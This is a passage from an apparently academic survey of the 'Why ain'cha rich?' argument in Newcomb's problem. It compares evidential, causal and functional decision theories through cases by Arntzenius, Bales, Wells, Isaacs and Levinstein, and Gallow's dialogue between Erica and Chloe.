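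If Harry divides the possibilities into "the Yankees win" and "the Red Sox win", betting on the Yankees is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2, or 70 cents. If he instead divides them into "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet", betting on the Red Sox looks $1 better in both cases, but he will lose an average of 70 cents per bet if he reasons this way.

Arntzenius takes that loss as a sign that Harry chose the wrong states, because winning is correlated with which bet he places. The contents of the box in Newcomb's problem are also correlated with the choice, but Arntzenius, who defends two-boxing, keeps them as his states. He can defend the difference on principle, because Harry's choice of bet affects whether he wins it, while a player's choice of boxes doesn't affect what is in them. But that defence comes from CDT, and the averages look equally bad for the bettor and the two-boxer.

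### From richer to rational

One-boxers have long taunted two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Ahmed and Price (2012), in *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’*, turn the taunt into the argument that Weatherson quotes, which has four steps:

1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxers earn more on average than two-boxers.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. Therefore one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
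4. Therefore CDT commits anyone who faces the problem to the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price then conclude that taking one box is rational.

The words "does better" can describe either groups or individuals, and the argument shifts from one to the other. If step 3 means only that people who take one box end up richer, it follows from the first two steps, but the conclusion about rationality then needs the principle that restates EDT. If step 3 means that a given player would get more by one-boxing than by two-boxing, it doesn't follow from the record.

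*Two-boxing is irrational* offers a reason to prefer the first reading. It argues that once an agent expects to take both boxes, the only aim that could justify her choice is "getting more than I would" otherwise. A one-boxer can state her aim without this comparison, for instance as leaving with a million dollars. The contrast is real, but she can't work out how to pursue her aim from the aim alone. She also has to regard taking one box as a way of getting the million, and a causal theorist will say that it is only a sign that the million is already there.

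Step 4 also assumes that CDT recommends two-boxing, which depends on how the predictor works. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) considers a predictor who simulates the player's thoughts. Someone choosing can't tell whether she is the real player or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. With near-perfect prediction and an even chance of being either, taking one box gains the real player $1,000,000 half the time and costs her $1,000 the other half, so CDT values it at $499,500 more than taking both. EDT also recommends one-boxing, so the record can't favour either theory. The paper claims that very accurate prediction is conceivable only with such a simulation. If that is right, CDT also recommends one-boxing in the cases where one-boxing looks most attractive. But a predictor who is right 90% of the time might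 not need such a simulation, in which case the two theories still disagree.

### Riches reserved for the irrational

Causal theorists answer that the two groups were offered different sums. A one-boxer who found the million chose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and a two-boxer who found an empty box chose between nothing and $1,000. Allan Gibbard and William Harper concluded in 1978 that if someone predicts behaviour well and rewards predicted irrationality, "irrationality will be richly rewarded." Lewis repeats this conclusion in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) but prefers "pre-rewarded", because the choice comes after the reward and doesn't cause it. He writes that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million.

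Yudkowsky and Soares think it begs the question to explain away a new theory's success like this. They write that Newcomb's problem "doesn't punish rational agents; it punishes two-boxers." Lewis could agree that it punishes two-boxers, but he thinks they are the rational agents, for reasons unrelated to what they earn.

Frankfurt cases raise another objection to the causal theorists' reply that the two-boxer never had an opportunity to make more. In a Frankfurt case, a hidden controller would intervene if a woman were about to choose against his wishes, but she chooses as he wants without his intervention. *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* argues that anyone who accepts the usual claim that she has lost her opportunity to do otherwise can't also give this reply. Causal theorists who reject the usual claim can keep it.

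Lewis asks whether one-boxers and two-boxers can both accept Gibbard and Harper's moral. One-boxers might grant that a good enough predictor could enrich irrational people whatever rationality turned out to be, and the taunt would then lose its force for everyone. To test this, Lewis imagines the predictor announcing that he will now leave a million only for people he expects to make the choice that EDT calls irrational.

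Suppose taking both boxes is irrational according to EDT. The predictor then fills the opaque box for people he expects to take both, so taking both is evidence of getting $1,001,000, and EDT recommends it. Suppose instead that taking only the opaque box is irrational according to EDT. The predictor then fills it for people he expects to take only that box, as in the original problem, and EDT recommends taking only that box. If EDT is indifferent, the predictor never puts a million in the opaque box, so taking both boxes pays $1,000 more and EDT isn't indifferent. Each supposition leads to a contradiction, so the predictor can't carry out his plan if the players know about it and trust his accuracy.

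CDT's followers can therefore know, as they choose, that people who choose irrationally by their standard will be far richer, but EDT's followers can never be in that position. Lewis regretfully calls the result a standoff, because one-boxers can consistently reject the moral and two-boxers can consistently accept it. The asymmetry comes from EDT's definition, so it doesn't by itself favour EDT. If an agent can foresee when choosing that an option goes with more money, EDT recommends that option for that reason.

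Evidentialists reply that two-boxers expected all this, and Lewis admits that they "did not plead surprise." Schwarz discusses Arif Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* in a blog post, *Why ain'cha rich?*. According to Schwarz, Ahmed agrees that a two-boxer does best given the boxes in front of her but thinks this "looks beside the point". In Ahmed's view, causal theorists merely have an intuition that it matters how things would be if they acted otherwise, and they keep it despite overwhelming evidence that people who ignore this do better. Schwarz replies that evidentialists likewise merely have an intuition that it matters how things will be if they do act a certain way, and that they give up a guaranteed $1,000 for it.

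Because the outcome is foreseeable, a two-boxer can't blame her poverty on bad luck. But her actual defence is that the million was out of her reach, and foreseeing the outcome doesn't make that defence any stronger or weaker. In Schwarz's example, a person can foresee that first-class passengers will be richer than economy passengers without thinking that a more expensive ticket will make her rich.

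### Bales's deadlock

Adam Bales's *Richness and rationality* (2018) explains why neither side can win this exchange. Bales imagines a group of people, half with black hair and half blonde, who can each press a button marked "black" or one marked "blonde". Black-haired people get $1,000,000 for pressing the button that matches their hair, blonde people get $100 for doing so, and anyone who presses the other button gets nothing. If 99% of people press the matching button, those who press "black" average $990,000 and those who press "blonde" average $99. A blonde woman who knows her hair colour would still be foolish to press "black", because she would get nothing instead of $100.

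Bales explains what went wrong by proposing a condition for a fair comparison. The people compared must be in the same circumstances except for their decisions and whatever their decisions make a difference to. The comparison of button-pressers fails this condition because nobody's decision makes a difference to her hair. Both sides can accept the condition, since it leaves open what "making a difference" means.

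To apply it to Newcomb's problem, we have to say what "making a difference" means. If a decision makes a difference only to what it causes, one-boxers and two-boxers were in different circumstances and comparing their earnings is unfair. If a decision also makes a difference to what it is evidence for, the contents of the box fall within the exception and the comparison is fair. So the argument from riches defeats CDT only if we have already rejected CDT's account of making a difference. Bales criticises an argument *for* CDT on the same grounds. Everyone agrees that what we should do depends on the difference our decisions make, but a causal theorist who takes that to mean causal difference has assumed her conclusion.

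Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden had tried to break the deadlock in 2016 with a different case. Houdini, a perfect predictor, fills three crates according to which one he expects the agent to choose. Those who choose crate A get $1,000,000, and those who choose crate C get nothing. Hare and Hedden argue that a self-aware follower of CDT will choose C. She rules out A because B never pays less and pays more if Houdini predicted A. Once she is certain that she won't choose A, she is also certain that Houdini didn't predict it. In the remaining cases, C never pays less than B and sometimes pays more.

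In Newcomb's problem, evidential and causal theorists can each point to a comparison on which their own choice earns more. Hare and Hedden think causal theorists have no such comparison in the case of Houdini's crates. If Houdini expects an agent to choose C, all three crates are empty, so if we hold the contents fixed, she gets nothing whichever crate she opens. C therefore earns less than A on the evidential comparison and the same as A on the causal one.

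Bales replies that a causal theorist needs only a tie. We can conclude that choosing C was a mistake only by using the evidential comparison, which the causal theorist rejects. This does show that her position is consistent. But the case might still influence someone who hasn't decided between the two comparisons, because one counts against choosing C and the other gives no reason to prefer C to A. Bales also raises the possibility that making a difference is so central to practical rationality that no neutral argument could settle the dispute. The deadlock over Newcomb's problem suggests this but doesn't prove it, because the argument from riches is only one kind of argument.

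### A bettor who always loses

Arntzenius answers the taunt with a case in which followers of EDT end up poorer. Mary follows EDT and bets repeatedly on the same baseball games as Harry, with the same odds and payoffs. Before each bet, a perfect predictor of her choices and the games tells her whether she will win.

If he tells her that she will win, she expects to win $1 on the Yankees or $2 on the Red Sox, so she bets on the Red Sox. If he tells her that she will lose, she expects to lose $2 on the Yankees or $1 on the Red Sox, so she bets on the Red Sox again. She therefore always backs a team that loses 90% of its games. A follower of CDT still thinks the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning after the announcement, and bets on them every time.

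| | Told "you will win" | Told "you will lose" | Average per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT: always bets on the Red Sox | Wins $2 (10% of bets) | Loses $1 (90% of bets) | −$0.70 |
| CDT: always bets on the Yankees | Wins $1 (90% of bets) | Loses $2 (10% of bets) | +$0.70 |

Mary does $1 better than the causal bettor after either announcement, but $1.40 worse on average. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxers do $1,000 better whether the box is full or empty, but far worse on average. In Mary's case, the same reversal counts against EDT.

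This is consistent with Lewis's proof that EDT's followers can't foresee, when they choose, that another choice will be associated with more money. Mary can foresee her losses before the series begins. But she hears the announcement before she places each bet, and betting on the Red Sox then has the better prospects.

The causal bettor's profit depends on Arntzenius's assumption, stated in a footnote, that the bettor doesn't know he follows CDT and has no view about which bet he will place. Suppose he expected to bet on the Yankees and heard that he would lose. He would infer that the Red Sox were going to win and want to switch to them. If he expected to bet on the Red Sox, the same announcement would make him want to switch to the Yankees. His preference would be as unstable as that of the woman fleeing Death in Damascus, so we can't assume that every follower of CDT would earn 70 cents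 a bet.

Ahmed and Price make two objections to the case. One is that it is subtly incoherent. Here the 2011 preprint draws on the philosopher Michael Dummett's discussion of when someone can coherently believe that her acts influence the past. Dummett worried about people who can find out whether the earlier event happened before they decide how to act, and could then use that knowledge to break the supposed connection.

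This sort of trouble arises with a woman who bets on the Red Sox when she hears that she will win and on the Yankees when she hears that she will lose. If the Yankees are going to win, the predictor can't truthfully announce either outcome, because she would lose after hearing that she will win and win after hearing that she will lose. So for some bettors, no predictor can always make a true announcement. Such a predictor is possible for Mary and for the causal bettor, who each place the same bet whatever they hear, so the averages in the table are consistent. But the objection still matters, because Mary's reasoning requires her to consider what would accompany a bet on the Yankees after each announcement.

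Their second objection is that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. According to Schwarz, Ahmed's book develops a similar reply. When we ask which option foreseeably does better, we should use the evidence the agent has when she chooses. Someone who has heard that she will win should look at bets people place after hearing the same thing, and among those, bets on the Red Sox pay more.

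Schwarz accepts that EDT never foreseeably does worse in expected returns at the time of choice, calculated from ordinary conditional probabilities, but asks why this measure should be the one that matters. EDT tells an agent to maximise these returns, so if we score a theory by whether it maximises them, "the 'Why ain'cha rich?' argument for EDT has EDT as a premise." The statistics for Newcomb's problem originally seemed persuasive because they needed no such premise.

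An evidentialist has a reason for dividing the record by what people knew. Mary has heard the announcement, while a player in Newcomb's problem hasn't seen inside the opaque box, and it seems reasonable that only information an agent has should affect her choice. A causal theorist can accept that and still reject the average, because she denies that uncertainty about a fixed sum is a reason to act as though the player's choice could change it.

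Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes puts the evidentialist in a similar position. Followers of EDT end up as poor as followers of CDT. The people who get rich are those who would leave visible money behind. Arntzenius calls these people insane, though they do what FDT recommends. Ahmed can answer that someone looking at an empty box can't foresee getting anything from it. But if two-boxers' poverty is evidence against CDT, an evidentialist needs a reason why her own poverty in this case isn't evidence against EDT, and there isn't one in the record of earnings.

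### Which acts belong in the average

*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) turns Ahmed and Price's numbered argument back on EDT, using a case that needs no outside predictor. John's captors toss a fair coin in private. They will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. Before that, he goes through two rounds in a cell, with his memory erased after the first. In each round a light flashes either red or green. It is red 90% of the time after tails and 10% of the time after heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure that any later light is red too. He is certain he would make the same choice each time he saw red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

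Paying can't affect the coin. But if John is someone who pays, some of the red lights he sees are ones he bought, so a red light is weaker evidence of tails. The following figures are for 1,000 prisoners who would pay and 1,000 who would not:

| | Would pay | Would not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners tortured | 500 | 500 |
| Red lights seen by prisoners who are later tortured | 945 | 900 |
| Red lights seen by prisoners who are later freed | 145 | 100 |
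| Share of red lights followed by torture | 87% | 90% |
| Average amount paid | $1.09 | $0 |

Under EDT, John should pay, provided he cares enough about a three-point drop in his probability of torture, while under CDT and FDT he should keep his money. People who don't pay do better on average, and everyone can see that they do, so EDT recommends the foreseeably worse option.

An evidentialist could object that this argument should count occasions on which someone sees a red light, rather than prisoners. That count matches John's evidence, and payers fare better on it. Isaacs and Levinstein think this is the trouble with EDT, because payers improve the ratio only by giving themselves bad news more often. They hold that any sensible theory is optimal by its own standard, so the best way to criticise one is to make its standard look foolish. The case does that well, but its force comes from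 our judgment that buying a red light is pointless. Someone who doesn't share that judgment could look at both rows of the table and side with the payers.

Weatherson uses his game with the coin and the demon only to show that the argument from riches "overgenerates", since it favours EDT in Newcomb's problem and Gallow's causal theory in the coin game. He is not arguing against EDT, and he does not think the game supports Gallow's theory. He argues that better returns in a single problem mean little unless the rival theory never does better in any other problem. Skalse's method of constructing a losing problem for any decision theory suggests that no theory could meet that condition.

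Weatherson's game also avoids an objection that Ahmed raised to an earlier case by Ian Wells. Ahmed argued that the EDT and CDT players in Wells's case weren't in equivalent situations, because they expected to make different decisions later. In Weatherson's game, the two players have the same beliefs once the coin has landed tails and differ only in what they then choose.

The evidentialist could still count only the games in which the coin landed tails, where the EDT player comes out ahead. But as in the baseball case, averaging only over people with the same evidence applies EDT's own formula, so EDT passes every time. Averaging over whole games doesn't presuppose EDT, but EDT sometimes fails that test.

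Causal theorists also have to choose which cases to average over. Two-boxers earn more on average if we count only repetitions in which the contents of the opaque box stay the same, but Ahmed objects that nobody can justify choosing those repetitions without begging the question. Schwarz agrees, but he still thinks they are the right ones to count, because he believes that people face the same choice only if everything outside their control is the same. He adds that Ahmed can't justify grouping people by their evidence without begging the question either, and that FDT's defenders have the same problem when they group people who see a full box with those who see an empty one.

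## Comparing agents given the same opportunities

Lewis complained that the predictor makes one-boxers better offers than two-boxers. We could meet this complaint by finding a case in which followers of both theories get the same offers equally often, and seeing who ends up richer. *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (Ian Wells, 2019) presents such a case, in which followers of CDT end up richer. Gallow's dialogue between Erica the one-boxer and Chloe the two-boxer explores whether we could also equalise opportunities in Newcomb's problem and similar games.

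### A coin, a predictor and a light

Wells starts with a game that has no predictor. A distributor tosses a fair coin, then puts a $6,000 cheque in a box if it lands heads or a $4,000 invoice if tails. The player has to take the box, but she can choose whether to pay $3,000 for it or nothing. Watson always takes it for free and gains an average of $1,000 a month. Dudley always pays and loses an average of $2,000.

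Dudley finds the cheque as often as Watson does, so the coin can't explain his poverty. Wells concludes that riches are a sign of good choices when opportunities are equal. In Newcomb's problem opportunities are unequal, and he thinks one-boxers are richer because more of them had a million to take.

To separate EDT from CDT, Wells adds a predictor and a light. After the distributor fills the box, the predictor forecasts whether the player will pay the $3,000, then sets the light as follows:

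| | Forecast: takes the box for free | Forecast: pays $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque in the box | On | Tosses a fair coin |
| Invoice in the box | Tosses a fair coin | Off |

The player can look at the light before deciding whether to pay for the box, or pay a $2,000 fee to decide without looking. For simplicity, suppose the predictor is always right, though Wells gets the same results with one who is right 99% of the time.

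Eva follows EDT and can foresee her own choices. If she saw the light on, paying for the box would prove that it held the cheque, for a net gain of $3,000. Taking it for free would leave a one-in-three chance of the invoice, for an average gain of $2,667, so she would pay. If she saw the light off, taking the box for free would prove that it held the invoice, for a loss of $4,000. Paying would leave a one-in-three chance of the cheque, for an average loss of $3,667, so she would pay in this case too.

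Before she looks, though, neither choice is evidence about what is in the box, so she values taking the box for free at $1,000 and paying for it at −$2,000. Because she knows that looking would lead her to pay for the box, she gives up $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, then takes the box for free. She loses an average of $1,000 a month.

Casey follows CDT. Whatever the box contains, she will be $3,000 better off if she takes it for free, so she does that whatever the light shows and gains an average of $1,000 a month. An FDT agent would do the same, because the coin that determined the contents doesn't depend on her algorithm.

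| | Light on | Light off | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks, then pays for the box | $3,000 (25% of months) | −$3,667 (75% of months) | −$2,000 |
| Looks, then takes it for free (Casey) | $2,667 (75% of months) | −$4,000 (25% of months) | $1,000 |
| Pays the fee, then takes it for free (Eva) | Doesn't look | Doesn't look | −$1,000 |

Players who pay for the box do $333 better than Casey after either light but $3,000 worse on average. The same kind of reversal ruined Mary, Arntzenius's baseball bettor. But Mary's causal rival made steady profits only if he had no view about which bet he would place. Wells shows that if bettors can pay a small fee to silence the predictor, a causal bettor who understands her own reasoning would pay it, as an evidential bettor would, and would end up no richer. Casey's advantage is more secure because taking the box for free is $3,000 better whatever she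 expects to do.

### Objections to Wells's case

An evidentialist might say that Eva loses money only because she can't bind herself. If she could commit at the outset to looking at the light and then taking the box for free, EDT would recommend doing so, and she would earn as much as Casey. Wells cites a principle from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne that supports this defence. According to the principle, a theory's counterintuitive results don't count against it if they arise only for agents who can't bind themselves.

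Wells replies that Casey can't bind herself either, so this inability can't explain why Eva does worse. He accepts only a weaker principle, which excuses a theory for a bad result when none of its rivals can avoid that result without binding. CDT avoids Eva's loss without binding, so this principle doesn't excuse Eva's theory.

This answers the excuse well, but an evidentialist can turn the answer against CDT. Suppose two agents learn about Newcomb's problem before the predictor examines them, and neither can bind herself. Both agree that it would be best to become someone who takes one box. The EDT agent later takes one box without any help, while the CDT agent takes both and usually ends up poorer. Since neither could bind herself, that inability can't explain the gap. Wells could still reply that the agents' dispositions affect what the predictor puts in the opaque box, whereas nothing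 about Eva or Casey affects the distributor's coin.

Arif Ahmed replies in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020) that Wells has not presented a decision problem in which followers of EDT end up poorer than followers of CDT despite having the same opportunities. According to Ahmed, Wells's example can yield four decision problems, and followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each, though the followers of EDT typically have better opportunities.

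The choice after the light comes on fits this description. Players who pay for the box average $3,000, compared with $2,667 for those who take it for free. But the payers' boxes always contain the cheque, while only two-thirds of the other players' boxes do. If we consider this choice alone, we are again comparing people who had different amounts in front of them.

At the earlier stage, when players decide whether to pay the fee, the cheque is equally likely for everyone. Weatherson reports Ahmed's objection that Eva and Casey have different evidence about what they will do later. This matters because EDT and CDT give the same advice about the fee to agents who expect to make the same later choice. An agent who expects to pay $3,000 after looking should pay the $2,000 fee to avoid that, and one who expects to take the box for free should not pay the fee. A CDT agent who expected to convert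 to EDT before the second stage would pay it too.

Weatherson doubts that this rescues EDT. In Newcomb's problem, too, a two-boxer thinks the opaque box is probably empty and a one-boxer thinks it is probably full. If a difference like that makes a comparison unfair, the argument from riches can't be used against CDT either. An evidentialist could answer that the difference in Newcomb's problem comes from the choice we are comparing, whereas Eva and Casey differ about a separate choice they haven't yet made. That seems right, but Eva loses money because of how EDT's advice at one stage combines with its advice at the other, and we miss this if we compare one choice at a time.

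Ahmed presents a case in which followers of CDT have the same opportunities as followers of EDT but end up poorer. If his case and Wells's both succeed, comparing agents with equal opportunities does not consistently favour either theory.

### Chloe looks for a fair long run

Wells had to build a special case. Chloe wants a general rule that connects rational choice with riches, including in games where the predictor's forecast determines where the money is. She and Erica write what an act X would earn on average in the long run of someone who chooses A as follows:

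CER(X given A) = Σ P(K given A) × V(X, K)

CER stands for "Chloe-expected return". K is a state that the agent's choice doesn't affect, such as the million being in the opaque box, and V(X, K) is what X pays in that state. In Newcomb's problem, CER(one box given two boxes) is the $100,000 that one-boxing would earn on average in the situations a two-boxer faces over the long run.

Suppose an agent has two options, A and B. Erica calls A irrational if B earns more in its own long run, that is, if CER(B given B) > CER(A given A). In Chloe's first proposal, A is irrational if B would earn more in the long run of someone who chooses A:

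CER(B given A) > CER(A given A)

This rule counts against one-boxing and in favor of two-boxing, because two-boxing would earn $901,000 instead of $900,000 in the same long run. But it fails in a game with two doors, one black and one white. The predictor puts $100 behind the door it expects the player not to choose, and it is right 80% of the time.

- CER(black given black) = 20% × $100 + 80% × $0 = $20
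- CER(white given black) = 20% × $0 + 80% × $100 = $80

Under the rule, choosing black is therefore irrational, and so is choosing white, because the game is symmetrical. Gallow notes that the philosopher William Harper accepted that such cases have no rational choice, but Chloe would prefer not to accept this.

Her second proposal comes from noticing how she deliberated. Whenever she leaned towards one door, the other looked better, and the doors looked equally good only when she was 50% likely to choose either. So she decides to evaluate strategies, which can assign a probability to each act. A strategy S is irrational if some rival strategy R would earn more in the long run of someone who uses S:

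CER(R given S) > CER(S given S)

If Chloe always chooses black, a rival who always chooses white would earn $80 to her $20, so always choosing black is irrational. If she chooses each door half the time, the money will be behind each door half the time. She concludes that every strategy would then earn $50 in the long run, which makes the 50/50 strategy rational.

Erica points out that the 50/50 strategy earns only $20. Chloe treated her choice of door as independent of where the money was, but the predictor can foresee which door she will pick. When the money is behind the black door, she picks black only 20% of the time.

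Chloe asks whether the predictor might foresee only her strategy and not her individual picks. Erica replies that they know only that the predictor is 80% reliable at predicting which door a player picks. The show banned coins and dice, so Chloe's pick must be settled in her brain, which the predictor has scanned. With the right figure for her own strategy, Chloe's second proposal rules out even the 50/50 strategy, because always choosing white would earn $50 in the same long run.

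### Why a rival can't stay predictable

The mistake leads Chloe to the central discovery of the dialogue. If the predictor is 80% reliable whichever door a player picks, how often she picks black determines how often the money is behind it:

| How often she picks black | How often the money is behind black |
|---|---|
| Always | 20% |
| Half the time | 50% |
| Never | 80% |

More generally, if the predictor is 80% reliable and she picks black with probability *b*, the money is behind black with probability 0.8 − 0.6*b*. So the money is behind black half the time only if *b* is one half.

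When Chloe imagines a rival who always picks white in Chloe's 50/50 long run, the money stays behind each door half the time. The rival therefore finds the money in half the games, and the predictor is right about her only half the time. To make the predictor 80% reliable about the rival, we have to move the money, and then the rival no longer faces the same long run as Chloe. We therefore can't equalise both their opportunities and their predictability.

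Newcomb's problem has the same difficulty. If we put a one-boxer into the two-boxer's long run, the opaque box is full 10% of the time, so the predictor is right about her only 10% of the time instead of 90%. The $100,000 that Chloe uses to defend two-boxing is therefore what a one-boxer would earn on average from a predictor who is nearly always wrong about her.

Erica concludes that the idea of equalising opportunities was confused from the start. She thinks that if one player is predictable, a fair comparison requires the other to be predictable too, and her comparison meets that condition. But a causal theorist can ask, about each game separately, what a single different choice would have brought with the money where it was. This avoids imagining a rival who keeps making the opposite choice while the predictor keeps failing, although it applies CDT's supposition rule to each game, which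 Erica has no reason to accept.

### Treating everyone as unpredictable

Chloe first tries to restore fairness by treating herself as unpredictable too. In her third proposal, she calculates an "unpredictable expected return", or UER, for a strategy R in the long run of someone who uses S:

UER(R given S) = Σ P(K given S) × P(A given R) × V(A, K)

We add up the products for every combination of a state K and an act A. The calculation for CER uses P(A given R and K) in place of P(A given R), and so takes account of any correlation between the act a strategy selects and where the money is. UER ignores it. A strategy S is now irrational if some rival R has a higher unpredictable return in the long run of someone who uses S:

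UER(R given S) > UER(S given S)

The proposal rescues the 50/50 strategy in the door game, because every strategy has an unpredictable return of $50 in that long run. When there are two options, it also agrees with the version of CDT that Joyce, Skyrms and Arntzenius defend, and that Joyce applies to Death in Damascus.

Erica objects with a two-envelope game. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expects the player to take Y and nothing if it expects her to take X. The predictor is 90% reliable.

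If Chloe were sure to take X, X would have a 10% chance of containing the $100, so she would prefer Y. If she were sure to take Y, X would have a 90% chance of containing it, so she would prefer X. She is indifferent when that chance is 20%, which happens when she is seven-eighths likely to take X. Every strategy then has an unpredictable return of $20, so her third proposal approves of her strategy.

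But if she plays this way against a predictor who foresees her picks, she earns much less:

1/8 × $20 + 7/8 × 10% × $100 = $11.25

Erica takes Y every time and gets $20. When Erica asks why Chloe isn't rich, Chloe starts to say that she did as well as anyone could have in her own long run, then admits that this is false because she would have earned $20 by taking Y every time.

This objection doesn't depend on EDT's supposition rule. Envelope X is full in 20% of Chloe's games, so if we leave the money where it was, she would also have averaged $20 by taking X every time. She does worse than either simple strategy because she tends to take X when it is empty and Y when X is full. Her strategy would do as well as any other if she were unpredictable, but she knows she is predictable.

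### Wealth created and wealth held

In a 2019 draft of the dialogue, Gallow has Chloe realise that she has been making two separate claims. She has been saying that she would have done better than Erica in Erica's long run, and also that Erica squandered money by leaving the transparent box behind. All of her proposals so far developed the first claim, so she turns to the second. She agrees to consider each player in her own long run, but she no longer judges them by how much money they end up with. Instead, she measures how much each act squanders:

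CL(A) = CER(B given A) − CER(A given A)

CL stands for "Chloe loss". It is the average amount by which the other act would have beaten A in the long run of someone who chooses A. If it is negative, A has gained money compared with the alternative. In her fourth proposal, A is irrational if it squanders more than B does:

CL(A) > CL(B)

The loss is $901,000 − $900,000 = $1,000 for one-boxing and $100,000 − $101,000 = −$1,000 for two-boxing, so she should take both boxes. In the door game, each door has a loss of $80 − $20 = $60, so she may choose either. Every player squanders money in that game, but not needlessly, because neither choice would squander less.

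In the envelope game, someone who takes X earns $10 on average but would have earned $20 by taking Y, a loss of $10. Someone who takes Y earns $20 but would have earned $90 by taking X, a loss of $70. Chloe's rule therefore requires her to take X, even though it earns half as much as Y, which Erica calls silly.

Chloe answers that Erica's question about riches wrongly assumes that the world always rewards rational choices. An heir's fortune doesn't show that he invests wisely, since we also need to know what his choices contributed to it. She argues that we should likewise judge players by how much wealth their choices create and ignore what the predictor gave them. She measures the wealth an act creates by how much it avoids squandering. She answers Erica's taunt with "if you're so smart, why'd you lose so much money?", because by this measure two-boxing creates $1,000 and one-boxing destroys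 $1,000.

Erica suggests measuring earnings by how much a player's fortune grows. Hers grew by $1,000,000 when she took one box, and Chloe's grew by only $1,000. This seems to avoid counterfactuals, because it compares each player's fortune before and after her choice.

Chloe responds by changing when the predictor pays. Suppose it puts the opaque box's contents into each player's bank account the day before she chooses. She can't check her balance and decides only whether to take the $1,000. Erica agrees that this game is the same in every relevant respect, and she would still leave the $1,000 behind. But Erica's fortune now stays the same when she chooses, while Chloe's grows by $1,000, so by Erica's measure the earlier deposit has made Chloe the higher earner. Chloe concludes that we should compare a player's fortune with what it would have been if she had chosen the other act.

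This comparison again requires a supposition rule. Chloe keeps the contents of the boxes fixed when she considers the other act. If we let them vary with the choice, as EDT does, the wealth that A creates is CER(A given A) − CER(B given B). The following table shows average results by both methods:

| | Wealth held | Wealth created, contents fixed | Wealth created, contents vary with the choice |
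|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $900,000 | −$1,000 | $799,000 |
| Both boxes | $101,000 | $1,000 | −$799,000 |
| Either door | $20 | −$60 | $0 |
| Envelope X | $10 | −$10 | −$10 |
| Envelope Y | $20 | −$70 | $10 |

Erica can therefore accept that rational choices create wealth and still defend one-boxing. She says she gave up a thousand dollars to get the million. Chloe replies that the million was there whether or not Erica gave up the thousand. Erica's choice in one game doesn't affect the forecast in the next, so the predictor could have made all its forecasts before the first game. Erica's profitable long run would then already have been settled. Erica agrees that she didn't cause it, but she thinks it is enough that leaving the thousands behind is evidence that the millions are there.

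An FDT agent would assign credit in yet another way. She would count the million as a result of her algorithm's output if the forecasts depended on that algorithm, but as part of her inheritance if the predictor went by eye colour. We have to decide what counts as inheritance before we can subtract it from what players end up with.

Gallow's fourth proposal still gives causal theorists a consistent way to connect rationality with money, and it handles the door game better than Chloe's first rule. David Barnett reaches the same rule for choices between two options, though Gallow defends a slightly different one for three or more. The proposal also matches the rule that Gallow's follower used in Weatherson's coin game. But the envelope game shows that it guarantees little about actual earnings. Someone who wants $20 more than $10 can understand what Chloe means by wealth creation and still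 see no reason to take X.

### What counts as an opportunity

Wells considers agents' opportunities equal when they face the same circumstances equally often. Following Lewis, he takes a circumstance to be a full specification of how the things an agent cares about do and don't depend causally on what she does now. By this standard, a two-boxer whose opaque box is empty has no opportunity to get a million.

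In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed shows that we could use "opportunity" differently. On the causal theorist's definition, an agent has an opportunity to get something if she would get it by choosing one of her options, where "would" keeps fixed whatever her choice doesn't cause. If we use a backtracking "would" instead, as Horgan's one-boxer does, the two-boxer did have an opportunity to get the million, because the predictor would have foreseen her taking one box.

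Ahmed argues for a broader notion of opportunity using the example of a two-button machine. Pressing O pays Jones $1,000, and pressing M pays nothing. A hidden controller named Black wants anyone who presses M to receive a million dollars. A chip in Jones's brain can detect a pattern that always occurs a few seconds before someone decides to press M. If the chip detects it, Black reprograms the machine so that either button pays an extra million. The pattern doesn't occur, and Jones presses O and gets $1,000.

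Ahmed argues that Jones had an opportunity to press M but, thanks to Black, no opportunity to press M without getting the million. He concludes that Jones had an opportunity to get the million. A causal theorist can reply that Black hadn't reprogrammed the machine, so Jones would have got nothing if he had pressed M. Ahmed accepts that this defeats the argument if all opportunities are causal, but he questions whether lacking a causal opportunity is always an excuse.

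He considers a version of Newcomb's problem from MacAskill, in which the opaque box may contain a wish that would save a million terminally ill children and the transparent box contains a stick of gum. He thinks we could reasonably blame someone who took both boxes, even if she could truthfully say that the opaque box was already empty. Many people will share that reaction, but a causal theorist may say they are reacting to what the choice reveals about her, since taking the gum harmed nobody.

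Erica treats two people as facing the same choice if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. We can check this without considering what either would have got by choosing differently. By this standard, she and Chloe faced the same choice in Newcomb's problem. But to conclude that they had the same opportunities, we also have to accept that it doesn't matter whether one of them had a million dollars in front of her, and Chloe rejects that.

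Suppose we try to satisfy both sides by requiring that agents have the same evidence and that each state is equally common among agents who choose different acts. Then P(*K* given *A*) is the same for every act, so in a single choice EDT and CDT assign the same value to each option and don't disagree about what to choose.

Wells avoids this result with two stages. Before anyone looks at the light, the chance of the cheque is 50% by both EDT's and CDT's standards, and Eva and Casey agree that the best plan is to keep the fee and take the box for free. After Eva sees the light, paying for the box becomes evidence that it contains the cheque, and the opportunities are no longer equal by her standard. Casey's $1,000 a month counts against EDT only if the plan that looked best beforehand should still guide Eva after she sees the light.

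## Scoring choices before or after the evidence is in

Two proposed measures of success differ on whether to judge Eva's choice from before or after she looks at the light. William MacAskill would judge a choice by what the agent knows when she makes it. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, would judge her whole policy by the problem's prior, the probabilities before she observes anything. Neither proposal mentions causes, evidence or algorithms, so each is arguably neutral.

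### Guaranteed Payoffs and Bomb

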